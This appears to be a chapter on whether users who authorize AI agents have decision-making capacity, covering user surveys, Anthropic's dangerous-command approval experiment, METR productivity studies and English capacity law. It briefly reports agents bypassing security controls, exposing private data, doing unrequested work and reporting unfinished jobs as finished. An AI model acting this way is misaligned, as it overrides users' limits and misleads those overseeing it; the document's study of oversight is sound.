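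To learn how widespread the failures were, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users and showed each of them short scenarios of five kinds. Fifteen of the 17 people asked had seen an agent defer to them against the evidence. Only five of 17 had seen one bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen one expose private information. These numbers count people who had ever seen a failure, so someone who has used an agent every day for a year may have seen several kinds and still find it reliable on most tasks. Users can also report only the failures they noticed, and they generally thought the more serious failures were harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61).

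An assessor who simply asks "What could go wrong?" will probably underestimate what a user knows. Before showing survey participants the scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific, relevant failure, and their answers covered just 14 of the 23 kinds. Once they had read the scenarios, each kind was recognised by at least one participant. Some may have been too ready to see their own experience in a vivid story, but describing a case and asking what the user would expect to happen would still be fairer than asking an open question.

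After a failure, users most often changed their instructions (36 percent of the longer-term changes they described). Others restricted the agent's permissions or checked its work by hand. One participant discarded all the agent's changes, redid the job and began to review every change before accepting it. This participant still rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. People who had experienced a failure generally thought it less serious than people who had only imagined one, and were more willing to keep delegating.

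These users changed how they worked, which suggests they understood that the mistakes agents make could affect them too. They are then entitled to decide that an agent is worth the trouble and keep using it. Their calm may still mislead others, because the survey recruited people who use agents often, and anyone who gave up after a disaster was unlikely to take part. The failures that users remember as minor may also be the ones they caught in time.

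### Do people know any more about their doctors?

People also authorize doctors, pilots and accountants without knowing much about them. A passenger cannot explain how a pilot recovers from a stall and has probably never met the pilot. Asked to rank three pilots, the passenger would do no better than Kim and colleagues' participants did with three coding agents. Nobody doubts the passenger's capacity to decide to board the plane, so the same kind of ignorance should not count against people who use agents.

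This reply is right about the agent's inner workings and exact error rates, and inclusivity requires something like it. But the passenger does know that a competent authority examined the pilot before she could fly passengers, tests her again at intervals, and can take away her licence. No comparable licence exists for an agent that reads a stranger's email, and the studies of prediction suggest that users would have trouble examining agents themselves.

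A licence also shows people what to trust someone with. They don't take a pilot's skill at flying as evidence that she can do their taxes. But an agent may offer to do unrelated jobs in the same chat window, and participants in Biswas and colleagues' study carried their confidence from one task to another even when it was undeserved.

Professionals and their clients also share unstated norms. An accountant who needs a receipt from a client's filing cabinet does not read the personal letters in it, and she asks before doing something the client cannot undo. Many of the failures described on Reddit are breaches of such norms, like doing work nobody requested or reporting an unfinished job as finished. One user of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, complained that a human colleague would have paused to ask. The students who expected OpenClaw to wait before sending may have assumed it would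 follow the same norms as a good secretary.

This difference may be shrinking. Between January 2025 and June 2026, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31 to 21 percent of reported failures, though complaints about wasted time and money made up a growing share. Most clients still have very little experience of how agents go wrong, whereas they have a lifetime's experience of how people do, including human professionals, who also break norms and sometimes steal.

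An accountant who carelessly loses a client's money can usually be held liable, and her insurer may cover the loss. But someone whose agent pays a false bill may have nobody to recover the money from.

People sometimes hire help without any of these protections, such as a neighbour's son who repairs computers, and nobody questions their capacity to do so. The lack of a licence, shared norms and clear liability therefore does not make users of agents incapable, but it adds to what they need to know. A passenger does not need to consider what an untested pilot might do, because somebody has tested this one. The woman who gives an agent her mailbox needs to know, besides the six facts already on her list, that nobody has vouched for it in the same way and that it may not stop where a person would. Most adults could understand this in a few minutes.

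## Software testers who approved a dangerous command

Someone who knows that an agent can do harm may still not think of that risk when the agent asks for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before running each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

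### The experiment

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused and 910 approved. The margin of error for the refusal rate is about two percentage points.

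Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two figures come from different people, not from the same people before and after they got tired. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when each tester saw the command. Testers may have stopped reading as the session went on, but people who click quickly also get through more requests, so some of those who reached the fiftieth may have been careless from the start.

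The testers had little reason to be careful. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and approving the command did not run anything dangerous. A tester who did read it may have assumed that the researchers would not let her wreck anything. Some testers may not have recognised the danger, since it is unclear how much they knew about commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but developers in a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Anthropic sells the agent and cited the result when it stopped asking most users for these approvals by default, so it had an interest in finding that people review commands badly.

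Anthropic also has figures from ordinary use, where people do have something to lose. Users approve 97 percent of single requests, but most requests are for safe, routine commands. It is more worrying that 62 percent of users had either used a mode that skips the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. But when Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39 percent of the time.

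A user may reject a plan because she wants a different feature, so the 39 percent does not measure how well people spot danger, but it suggests that many users read plans and compare them with what they want.

### Habit, fatigue and trust in the machine

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking, is one likely reason the testers approved the command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, summarises evidence that people in aviation and monitoring tasks overlook problems a system has failed to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. It also describes automation bias in people who make decisions with AI, including in medical diagnosis. Some users miss the signs of an error, while others think the system's judgment is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts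 strongly predicts the bias, and its size appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

Many of the testers had probably just stopped reading, though some may have trusted the agent in this way. Salerno and colleagues suggest that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An assessor of capacity would want to know which it was. If a tester trusts the agent, the assessor can ask where that belief came from. But a tester who clicks from habit may have no belief about the command at all, and probably did not decide anything about it.

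Many real requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found that users' review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent approve its own actions to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that file contains.

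Sometimes no amount of detail about an action is enough to judge it, because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information a person needs may lie outside the action. Suppose an agent asks to open a list of customers and, an hour later, asks to send an email. Each request is ordinary, and only someone who remembers the first will wonder what the email contains. Anthropic's testers had an easier job, because the danger was visible in the command itself.

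### The argument that the testers lacked capacity

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person who cannot use or weigh the relevant information is unable to decide, even if she understands it. Suppose a tester knows, and could say if asked, that the command on her screen would erase a disk. She approves it anyway, without using what she knows, because it is her sixtieth request and the previous 59 were harmless. According to the official notes to the Act, capacity is judged at the time the decision has to be made, and its loss may be partial or temporary. So perhaps she lacked capacity for those few seconds, although she had it earlier that day and would have it again after a rest.

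On this argument, the reason for her lapse should not matter, because a test of function measures what people can do with information. If a tester cannot apply her knowledge to the choice, her files are in as much danger as if she had dementia, and she needs someone to stop her just as much.

Research on anorexia lends the argument some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes interviews with ten young women who had the illness. They scored about as well as healthy people on the standard test of the four abilities, yet most of them meant to go on losing weight, and some valued thinness above life. Tony Hope, one of the researchers, later suggested with other colleagues that such a patient may know she is dangerously thin and still feel fat, much as a person knows that a stick in water is straight while seeing it as bent. The feeling, rather than the knowledge, then determines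 her choice. Many people think she lacks capacity, even though her considered belief is true. If knowledge that has no influence on a choice is not enough for her, it is hard to see why it should be enough for a tester whose choice is determined by habit.

The argument is correct that the 910 approvals were poor evidence of what the testers wanted. If a real agent had destroyed someone's work after such a click, it would be strange to say that the owner had considered the matter and agreed. But making a decision carelessly is different from being unable to make one.

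### Lacking an ability and failing to use it

Under English law, the answer to the argument is that incapacity requires an impairment. The official notes give psychiatric illness, learning disability, dementia, brain damage and a toxic confusional state as examples. Local Government Lawyer's *The functional test for capacity* summarises a case in which the Court of Appeal confirmed that a person does not need a formal diagnosis. A lawyer could therefore try to argue that tiredness is a temporary disturbance, and this might succeed for someone who had gone several nights without sleep. But healthy people pay less attention to an event that has been harmless 50 times in a row, and if that counted as a disturbance, nearly everyone would have one by the end of a working day.

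American doctors would reach the same result using Grisso and Appelbaum's conditions for a failure of appreciation. A tester who expects the fifty-first request to be harmless has good evidence for that belief, so it is not irrational, even though it turns out to be false. Her mistake is to stop checking, and no impairment explains it.

Treating approval of the command as evidence of incapacity would also conflict with inclusivity. About 86 percent of the testers approved it, as did about 95 percent of those who had already seen 50 requests. A standard that so many testers fail must be measuring something other than capacity.

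These replies cover what the law or the theory permits, but they don't explain why it is reasonable to treat the testers as capable. The better explanation is that the testers had an ability and did not use it. In a dispute about risk, the Stanford entry uses the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She has not lost the ability to make omelettes when the tenth goes wrong. Similarly, the Act's test is whether a person is *unable* to use the information, and one failure to use it does not settle that.

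The 39 percent figure indirectly supports this reading. Users who approve nearly every individual request still turn down a large share of plans, so as a group they can assess what an agent proposes and refuse it. But the figure comes from Anthropic's customers, not the testers, and spotting a dangerous command takes different knowledge from disliking a plan.

Capacity can also lapse for a short time, for example after a dose of medication. An assessor could test whether the fiftieth request has the same effect as a sedative by pointing at the screen and saying, "Read that line again. Do you want it to run?" A heavily sedated patient would still be unable to answer, but most testers who knew what the command did would presumably say no at once. The vendor recorded only whether they approved, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds, but the next experiment could include the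 question. The anorexia patients differ from the testers here, because most still meant to lose weight even though they talked at length with interviewers about their illness and its treatment.

The cook succeeds nine times out of ten, but testers late in a session succeeded only about one time in 20. People who use agents at work will mostly be busy when they get requests, so an ability they show only under better conditions won't protect them. Capacity law calls for trying every practicable form of help before finding someone unable to decide. For the testers, that would mean changing how the agent asks for approval.

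### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Overconfidence differs from inattention, because an overconfident person may have thought carefully and still be wrong. The best-known example among AI users comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

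The trial's result is now dated because it tested the tools of early 2025. In a second experiment, which METR (2026) began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4 percent less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. They are probably too low, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026.

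Models have improved further since. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compared the two models with each other, so it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI.

People may still overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed. Their median estimates of how much it had multiplied the value of their work, which is closer to what an employer cares about, ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated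 the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR tentatively thinks this made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected.

A false belief about how much time an agent saves could affect the decision to use one, but it is no stronger a reason to find incapacity than the testers' inattention. Economics specialists predicted that AI would cut the time in the 2025 trial by 39 percent, and machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent. Both groups were further off than the developers, though they had no stake in feeling productive. The answers from METR's staff suggest that evidence can correct this belief, as it can correct an ordinary mistake about a chatbot but usually not a delusion.

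The later results give another reason. Capacity is supposed to be a fact about the person, but whether a belief is true depends partly on the world. An assessor in the spring of 2025 might have found a developer incapable because he insisted that AI saved him time. A year later, the developer would probably have been right, and the assessor would have had to reverse the finding because Anthropic and its competitors had released better models, even though nothing about the developer's mind had changed.

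In English law, people can have capacity without believing the relevant information, as the Court of Appeal held in a case summarised by Local Government Lawyer. Disbelief may show that someone cannot understand, use or weigh the information, but the assessor has to establish that separately. An overconfident developer who hears about the 2025 trial and replies that he is an exception does not fail the test for that reason alone, and neither does an executive who says the same about a company.

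### The same click by someone with a brain injury

Suppose one of the testers were Martin, whose brain injury made it hard for him to learn about false bills, and that he and a woman with no injury both approved the dangerous command. Nobody would assess the woman, but an assessor who already doubted Martin might take his approval as further proof that he cannot use or weigh information.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the international convention on disability rights, objects to this kind of unequal treatment. Its *General comment No. 1 (2014)* separates two ideas that capacity law joins. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with circumstances. Legal capacity is the power to hold rights and to act on them, for instance by signing a contract. The Committee holds that everybody has legal capacity,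 and that a real or supposed lack of mental capacity never justifies taking it away.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says states have taken away people's legal capacity because of a diagnosis, a decision with bad consequences, or poor decision-making skills. English judges also reject the first two grounds. For example, the judgment in 39 Essex Chambers' *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* warns against "penalising individuality and demanding conformity". But the third ground is the functional test, which the Mental Capacity Act uses. The Committee thinks this test is flawed because authorities apply it to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and because it depends on assessors being able to judge accurately the inner workings of someone's mind, then denies a basic right to anyone who fails.

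Anthropic's experiment strengthens the charge of discrimination because it shows how common it is to approve a dangerous command, even among people whose capacity nobody would think of assessing. Almost nobody would pass a test that counted this mistake as incapacity in everyone, and counting it only in people with a diagnosis would discriminate against them.

Courts have tried to keep the diagnosis from biasing the assessment by asking first whether the person can make the decision and only then about the diagnosis, as in *JB*. In *CT v London Borough of Lambeth*, a 2025 appeal summarised by ICLR (2025), the judge found that an earlier judge had merged the two questions, which risked implying that anyone with an impairment lacks capacity. Mental Health Law Online's *CT v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025) reproduces the appeal judge's ten points for assessors. The first is to apply the Act's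 principles without discrimination, so that people with impairments keep an equal right to make the decisions they can make with support.

This order is fairer to Martin, but it does not remove the dilemma. If a careless click did show an inability to decide, Martin and his neighbour would both fail the first question, but only Martin would fail the second. The dispute is therefore about the impairment requirement itself. Lawyers and others held three roundtables on whether the Act complies with the convention, and the first was about this "diagnostic threshold", according to a discussion paper from 39 Essex Chambers (2014).

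Defenders of the requirement can say that it prevents officials from taking decisions away from healthy adults who are merely foolish, distracted or tired. They can also deny that Martin and his neighbour have failed in the same way. She would probably refuse the command if someone asked her to look again. If Martin would too, he has capacity despite his injury. If he still approves it after a clear explanation, a rest and several more attempts, he has a difficulty that she does not have, and the assessor has learned this from his response to help, not from his diagnosis.

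This is a good answer to the dilemma as it applies to the click, but it leaves a smaller problem. Once the response to help has shown who can decide, it is not obvious what the impairment requirement adds. A few people with no identifiable impairment will presumably keep approving the command after every kind of help. They are as unable to decide as Martin, but only he has the decision taken from him, because only he has an identifiable impairment.

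Some critics would therefore delete the requirement and apply the functional test to everybody. Most of the 910 would pass easily if the test concerns what people can do with reasonable help rather than what they did on their sixtieth request. But public authorities would gain a new power to overrule healthy adults, and they could plausibly use it on people who are poor, difficult or unpopular. The Committee's doubt about whether anyone can assess another person's mind would also remain, and the poor agreement between psychiatrists in Kim's study of Alzheimer's patients gives it some support.

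The Committee would replace the test with support. People could choose someone they trust to help them decide, and banks and other institutions would have to give customers information in a form they can understand. Safeguards would protect people from deception and manipulation but respect their "right to take risks and make mistakes". If nobody can discover what a person wants even after significant efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on their own view of her interests.

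Much of this would suit users of agents well, but it runs into trouble with serious cases if it replaces capacity completely. When a car crash leaves someone unconscious, other people have to decide about her treatment, and they have to judge that she cannot state her wishes before they can interpret them. Ms. A could state hers clearly on the night she tried to reach her dead brother through ChatGPT, but they conflicted with almost everything she would have wanted a month earlier. A supporter who had to follow her will and preferences would first have to decide which of them were hers, and this judgment looks a lot like an assessment of appreciation.

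For routine approvals, it is simpler to stop asking about capacity. The Stanford entry lists capacity as one of four conditions for valid consent, along with receiving the relevant information, understanding it and choosing voluntarily. A fully capable person can therefore give a defective approval. The 910 testers gave poor consent to the dangerous command, and so did Martin, for much the same reasons. Calling their consent poor does not require taking away anyone's rights, and it shifts attention from the people who clicked to the people who designed the request.

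### Repairing the conditions of choice

If the fault lies largely in the request, the information in it should change first. It could state the effect of a command, such as "This will delete the folder with your tax records." Salerno and colleagues recommend that it also show whether the user could recover what was lost, so that people do not treat every deletion as equally risky. They add that more information does not always make an agent easier to oversee, so a designer would have to choose the few facts that bear on the decision.

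People also need fewer requests. An agent could ask users to approve a whole plan, since they already give plans more thought. It may still meet an obstacle halfway through and try something that nobody approved, but users would then only have to consider departures from the plan, which are the requests most worth reading.

Another way is to let people set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sets up an experiment to compare this with two alternatives. Participants follow an AI assistant through 18 actions in one simulated day, as it sorts their email and calendar, gets them to the airport and finishes their travel plans. One group allows or denies each action. A second group lets the assistant act when it judges that an action fits the request and ask when it is unsure. A third group first writes standing rules, which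 the assistant then follows. Standing rules are attractive because users can make decisions when they are not in the middle of something else.

It also has a risk. According to Anthropic's figures, by June 2026 almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. Someone who writes a rule because she is tired of approval requests makes one careless decision that covers every later request. A designer could reduce the risk by showing her, before she saves the rule, a few of the most harmful things it would allow.

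The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For an agent, that might mean occasionally showing users a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and telling them afterwards whether they caught it. Employers already test staff this way with fake phishing emails. Users might resent the trick, and they might learn to recognise only the imitations.

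Anyone who proposes such a repair can test it with Anthropic's method, by putting a dangerous command into the new kind of request and counting how many people refuse it. If most people refused, even late in a session, that would show that the testers had the ability all along much more convincingly than the 39 percent figure does. If most people still approved the command after being told plainly what they would lose, the request would be a less likely cause.

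## Giving away a house: should the standard rise with the stakes?

The testers who approved a dangerous command had nothing of their own to lose. If the same click could have emptied their savings, many people would want them to understand more before the approval counted as valid. English judges apply a similar rule to gifts, and it comes from a case about a house.

### The gift in Re Beaney

In *Re Beaney*, a mother with senile dementia transferred her house to a daughter. According to *Capacity Challenge*, an account by the law firm Nelsons, the mother was a widow and the daughter the eldest of three. ICLR's *In re Beaney, decd* (1978) records that the house was the mother's only asset of value.

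The judge, Martin Nourse, asked whether she could have understood the effect of the transfer if someone had fully explained its general meaning to her. A later High Court of Justice judgment, *Kicks & Anor v Leigh* (2014), sets out his reasoning and stresses that the test is whether a donor is able to understand the gift, whether or not anyone has explained it to her.

Nourse held that the understanding required depends on the transaction. A will always requires a high degree of understanding. For a gift, the degree depends on how much of her property the donor is giving away, and a low degree is enough if the gift is trivial compared with what she owns. If she gives away her only valuable asset, she needs as much understanding as for a will, because in practice the gift settles what her heirs will receive. She must then understand the extent of the property and the claims of everyone she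 might have given it to.

The mother could not meet that standard. A professor of neurology and a psychiatrist gave evidence, and her dementia was so advanced that she could not have had a lucid interval. The transfer failed because she could not even understand that she was making an outright gift, and she would probably have failed a much easier test too.

Nourse's rule could mean that a person making a larger gift must understand more facts, or that she must understand each fact better. A woman who gives her daughter a teapot needs to know that the teapot will now be her daughter's. If she gives her daughter the house, she also needs to know that her other children will inherit almost nothing. She has more facts to understand, but it does not follow that she must understand each one better. Much of the later argument about stakes depends on this distinction.

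### Gifts since the Mental Capacity Act

The 2005 Act contains no rule that the standard rises with the size of a gift, and judges disagreed about whether the Act had changed the older tests. The Act defines incapacity "for the purposes of this Act", and under its Code of Practice, judges deciding about wills or gifts can adopt the new definition if they think it appropriate. In a 2008 case about a will, the judge kept to the older law. Judges in 2013 and 2014 thought the Act's test could be used alongside the older law.

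*Kicks v Leigh* appears to have been the first reported decision to consider the question for a lifetime gift made after the Act came into force. Joyce Smith was living in a care home in 2010 when solicitors sold her house and paid nearly £293,000 into a joint account held by her daughter and son-in-law. After she died, two of her grandchildren challenged the gift. Stephen Morris, the deputy judge, held that *Re Beaney* still applied. He thought Parliament had written the Act's test mainly for the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for living people, rather than for courts reviewing past gifts. He added that the choice of test would have made no material difference to the outcome.

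Solicitors Journal's *Same rules apply* reports that the grandchildren could not prove incapacity, but they won because the judge found undue influence and ordered the daughter to return the money. The size of a gift matters under that doctrine too. If a donor trusts or depends on the recipient, and the gift is too large for ordinary affection to explain, the recipient has to show that the donor gave it freely and after informed thought. The law can therefore give donors more protection when the stakes are high without finding that they lacked capacity.

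### The sliding scale and its asymmetry

In medicine, this rule is called the sliding scale. Roth, Meisel and Lidz noticed an early version in their 1977 survey of capacity tests. When a treatment was clearly beneficial, patients tended to face an easy test if they accepted it and a hard one if they refused.

American bioethicists turned this habit into a theory in the 1980s. James Drane proposed three tiers of standards for capacity. *Complexity, not Severity* (Mellgard and Gligorov, 2022) describes the lowest and highest. At the lowest, a patient offered a low-risk treatment that will keep him alive need only be aware of his situation. At the highest, a patient who wants something harmful that goes against standard practice must understand and appreciate what his choice implies.

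Buchanan and Brock argued that the standard for capacity should vary with the expected harm or benefit of following the patient's choice. In their view, society assesses capacity to balance people's freedom to decide against their welfare. If only freedom mattered, doctors would follow any choice a patient could express. Because welfare matters too, they thought it should count for more when a mistake would be worse. English judges said similar things at the time. In 1992, Lord Donaldson declared that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required" (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, *Risk and Capacity*, 2025).

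The sliding scale has the odd consequence that a person may have the capacity to accept a treatment but not, at the same time, the capacity to refuse it. Suppose a woman will die without a safe and effective treatment. If she mistakenly accepts it, she loses little, but if she mistakenly refuses it, she dies. The scale therefore sets a higher threshold for refusing.

### The cook with more to lose

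The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a cooking student, who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten, to explain why it seems wrong for the standard to rise with the stakes. She is just as good a cook when her place at chef school depends on the next omelette as when she is only making breakfast. Similarly, a patient is no less able to follow an explanation when her answer could kill her.

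Culver and Gert hold that capacity is a property of the person, so someone who is competent to decide about a treatment should be free to accept or refuse it. They think the sliding scale confuses whether she can make the decision with whether others should respect it.

The philosopher Mark Wicclair finds it strange to say that accepting treatment takes much less ability than refusing it, since both require the patient to understand and weigh what will happen in either case. He also thinks doctors' promise never to overrule a competent patient for her own good means little under a sliding scale, because they can raise the standard of competence whenever they fear for her and then overrule her without breaking the promise. The danger of a low standard is that a patient who understands almost nothing may count as capable as long as she agrees with the doctor.

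Saks asks who decides what counts as harm. A doctor may see death as the worst outcome, while the patient is more afraid of living on a ventilator. If the doctor's values determine how risky a choice is judged to be, they also determine the standard the patient has to meet.

Supporters accept that the cook's skill stays the same, but they say that a finding of capacity also settles who has the final say. Failing one time in ten may be acceptable when the student makes her own breakfast, but a restaurant may reasonably want someone who fails less often. Brock also denies that the promise becomes empty. It would be empty if a doctor could find a patient incompetent merely because overruling her would be good for her, but the doctor still has to show that her abilities fall short.

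Supporters of the sliding scale disagree about the asymmetry, the idea that a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock accept it, and Brock also argues that accepting and refusing are different decisions, reached by different reasoning. Govert den Hartogh, another supporter of the scale, gives a better answer. He argues that a refusal may be a good reason to check a patient's capacity when an acceptance would not have been, but if the check shows that she cannot decide, her acceptance would have been equally invalid. This keeps the sensible part of the asymmetry, that doctors should look harder when a mistake could be fatal.

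Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that took a side. Twenty-two supported raising the threshold itself as risk increases. Twelve supported requiring only more evidence or certainty that the patient had reached a fixed threshold, and seven supported neither. These positions closely matched what the writers meant by capacity. Sixteen of the 17 publications that let outside circumstances count towards capacity supported a rising threshold, compared with none of the nine that treated capacity purely as a matter of inner abilities. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "capacity" means an ability or a right to decide, which no fact about patients could settle.

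### Whether clinicians adjust for risk

Doctors seem to take the stakes into account. Scott Kim and colleagues tested this in 2006 with an experimental video survey. As Mellgard and Gligorov describe the result, assessors' judgments of capacity varied with how risky they perceived the decision to be. This is some evidence for a sliding scale in practice, but perceived risk is hard to interpret, because an assessor who thinks a patient is confused may for that reason see the decision as riskier.

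For *Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues interviewed 26 psychiatrists in England, Scotland and New Zealand who advise on patients in general hospitals. Several said they raised the threshold when the risk was higher. Others said they looked for more evidence that the patient's abilities were intact. Some worried that a risky choice by someone with cognitive impairment reverses the presumption of capacity, so that the patient has to prove she can decide. The psychiatrists broadly agreed that high risk calls for a more thorough assessment.

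One of their cases resembles the cook's. A woman with anorexia had difficulty swallowing, and an assessor found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought. A psychiatrist reassessed her and found that she had capacity. Staff had made her mealtimes more flexible in the meantime, so the lower risk may not explain the whole change. But the psychiatrist thought the lower risk was significant, even though it was a fact about the food rather than her mind.

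### Complexity instead of severity

Mellgard and Gligorov would keep a sliding scale but tie it to a decision's complexity rather than its stakes, because decisions with severe consequences are not always complex. A patient with appendicitis may die without an operation, but his choice is easy to understand. Someone choosing between two chemotherapies with similar side effects and little benefit has much more to compare, even though refusing both might not do her much harm.

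They also measure complexity against the particular patient. Early Alzheimer's often spares old knowledge, so a woman who has had diabetes for 20 years may be able to make a decision about insulin but not follow a doctor's explanation of a lung disease she has just developed. The assessor has to find out what she can learn and compare but does not need to decide how bad each outcome would be, so this approach largely avoids Saks's objection.

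Their view offers another explanation for the result of Kim's study of Alzheimer's patients, in which psychiatrists judged fewer people able to consent to the riskier of two trials. The patients may have understood less about that trial because the material was harder, or the psychiatrists may have applied a higher standard because they were frightened by the brain surgery it involved. The results do not show which explanation is correct.

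Critics reply that complexity cannot explain the whole intuition, because people also want to be especially sure about choices that are simple but catastrophic. The proposal also leaves an asymmetry between accepting and refusing treatment. Mellgard and Gligorov concede that refusing dialysis may require a patient to understand how she would die, or to revise values she has held for years, so refusing could be harder for her than accepting.

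It is also doubtful that complexity calls for a higher standard. Fewer people pass an exam when its questions get harder, even if the pass mark stays the same. Shipsides and colleagues read the 2005 Act this way. They imagine two men with the same head injury who want to make a risky investment, one with a small part of his savings and the other with nearly all of them. The second man has to understand more, including what his future care will cost and whether he could still pay for it. He may therefore lack capacity when the first man has it, though the law applies the same standard to both. The Act also avoids the asymmetry, because each man must understand the consequences of both investing and not investing.

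The Act leaves less room for the other kinds of sliding scale. The Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Act, doubted that a grave decision required "greater capacity", as opposed to an ability to understand more. It did expect courts to require stronger proof when the consequences were grave. But in 2008 Lord Hoffmann held that there is only one civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities. Assessors can still spend more time and call in more experts when the stakes are high, and Shipsides and colleagues argue that human rights law may require this. In one case, the European Court of Human Rights criticised doctors in Ukraine for accepting a man's refusals of life-saving treatment without questioning his capacity, although he showed signs of mental disorder.

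*Re Beaney* fits this reading fairly well. Nourse required a woman giving away her house to understand her other children's claims, which someone making a trivial gift would not need to consider. A standard based on understanding the relevant facts gives most of the protection people want from a sliding scale, without requiring the assessor to find that a person can consent to something but lacks the capacity to refuse it.

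### An illustrative threshold

A simple model shows what a sliding scale would mean in numbers. The figures are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that a choice does not serve the person's own aims, L the loss if it does not, and A the value of letting a sound choice stand. If others respect the choice, the average result is (1 − p)A − pL. If they override it, count the result as zero. Respecting the choice is then better whenever

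p < A / (A + L)

Set A at $1,000 throughout.

| What the person could lose (L) | Respect the choice if p is below |
|---|---|
| $50, one small purchase | 0.95 |
| $9,000, a modest savings account | 0.10 |
| $400,000, a house | 0.0025 |

Others should allow the purchase even if it is very probably a mistake, but they should prevent the person from giving away the house unless the chance of a mistake is below one in 400.

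The steep fall comes largely from the model's assumption that a person's freedom has the same value whether she is buying a lamp or deciding where to live. Many people care far more about controlling the large decisions. If A rose with L and always equaled it, the limit would be 0.5 for the lamp, the savings and the house.

Counting an overridden choice as zero also assumes that whoever decides instead does no harm. Relatives often misjudge patients' wishes, so this assumption understates the harm they can do. The model also leaves out losses to other people, which may make up most of the total loss when an official relies on AI.

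p also doesn't measure capacity. Surely more than one in 400 healthy adults who buy or sell a house come to think it was a mistake by their own standards. If we used the model alone to decide who has capacity, we would take such decisions away from nearly everyone and violate inclusivity. We could apply it only to people whose abilities are already in doubt. Even then, nobody can estimate p precisely enough to use it. Psychiatrists often disagree on a simple yes-or-no judgment, so they could hardly tell a risk of one in 400 from one in 100.

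The model is still useful for showing how much depends on which loss an assessor uses for L, and with AI agents it is easy to use the wrong one.

### Twenty payments a day

Suppose a man lets an agent make up to 20 payments a day, each of up to $50. The setting he sees is "$50", but the agent can spend $1,000 a day, or $30,000 in 30 days. With A still at $1,000, the limit on p is 0.95 if the assessor considers one payment and about 0.03 if they consider all 30 days.

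The month is the better measure of the stakes because the man makes only one decision, which is to give the agent standing authority. He does not decide on the 400th payment when the agent makes it. English law treats some gifts similarly. Ryan-Morgan and Troup, in a chapter on the capacity to make a lifetime gift, explain that if a donor makes several gifts over a fairly short period, the test in *Re Beaney* applies to the gifts as a whole. Otherwise a person could give away the value of a house in small gifts without ever needing more than the understanding required for one of them. This reasoning is even more persuasive for an agent's payments, because a donor at least has to decide on each gift.

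Unlike gifts, payments usually buy something. The man would lose the full $30,000 only if every payment were worthless and he noticed nothing for a month. If he reliably checks his account once a week and stops the agent when something is wrong, the most he can lose between checks is $7,000, which puts the limit on p at about 0.13. An assessor should ask him how much the agent could spend before he next checks, and whether he could afford to lose that much.

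A standard based on complexity would differ here from one based on severity. Once somebody has done the multiplication for him, he can easily understand that the AI could spend $30,000 by the end of the month. The danger of unlimited access to his account would be even easier to understand, because it takes no arithmetic to see that the AI could spend everything he has. A safer arrangement, with separate limits for groceries and travel and a list of approved shops, takes longer to explain. If the standard depended only on how hard an arrangement is to explain, a person might be able to authorize the reckless arrangement but not the careful one.

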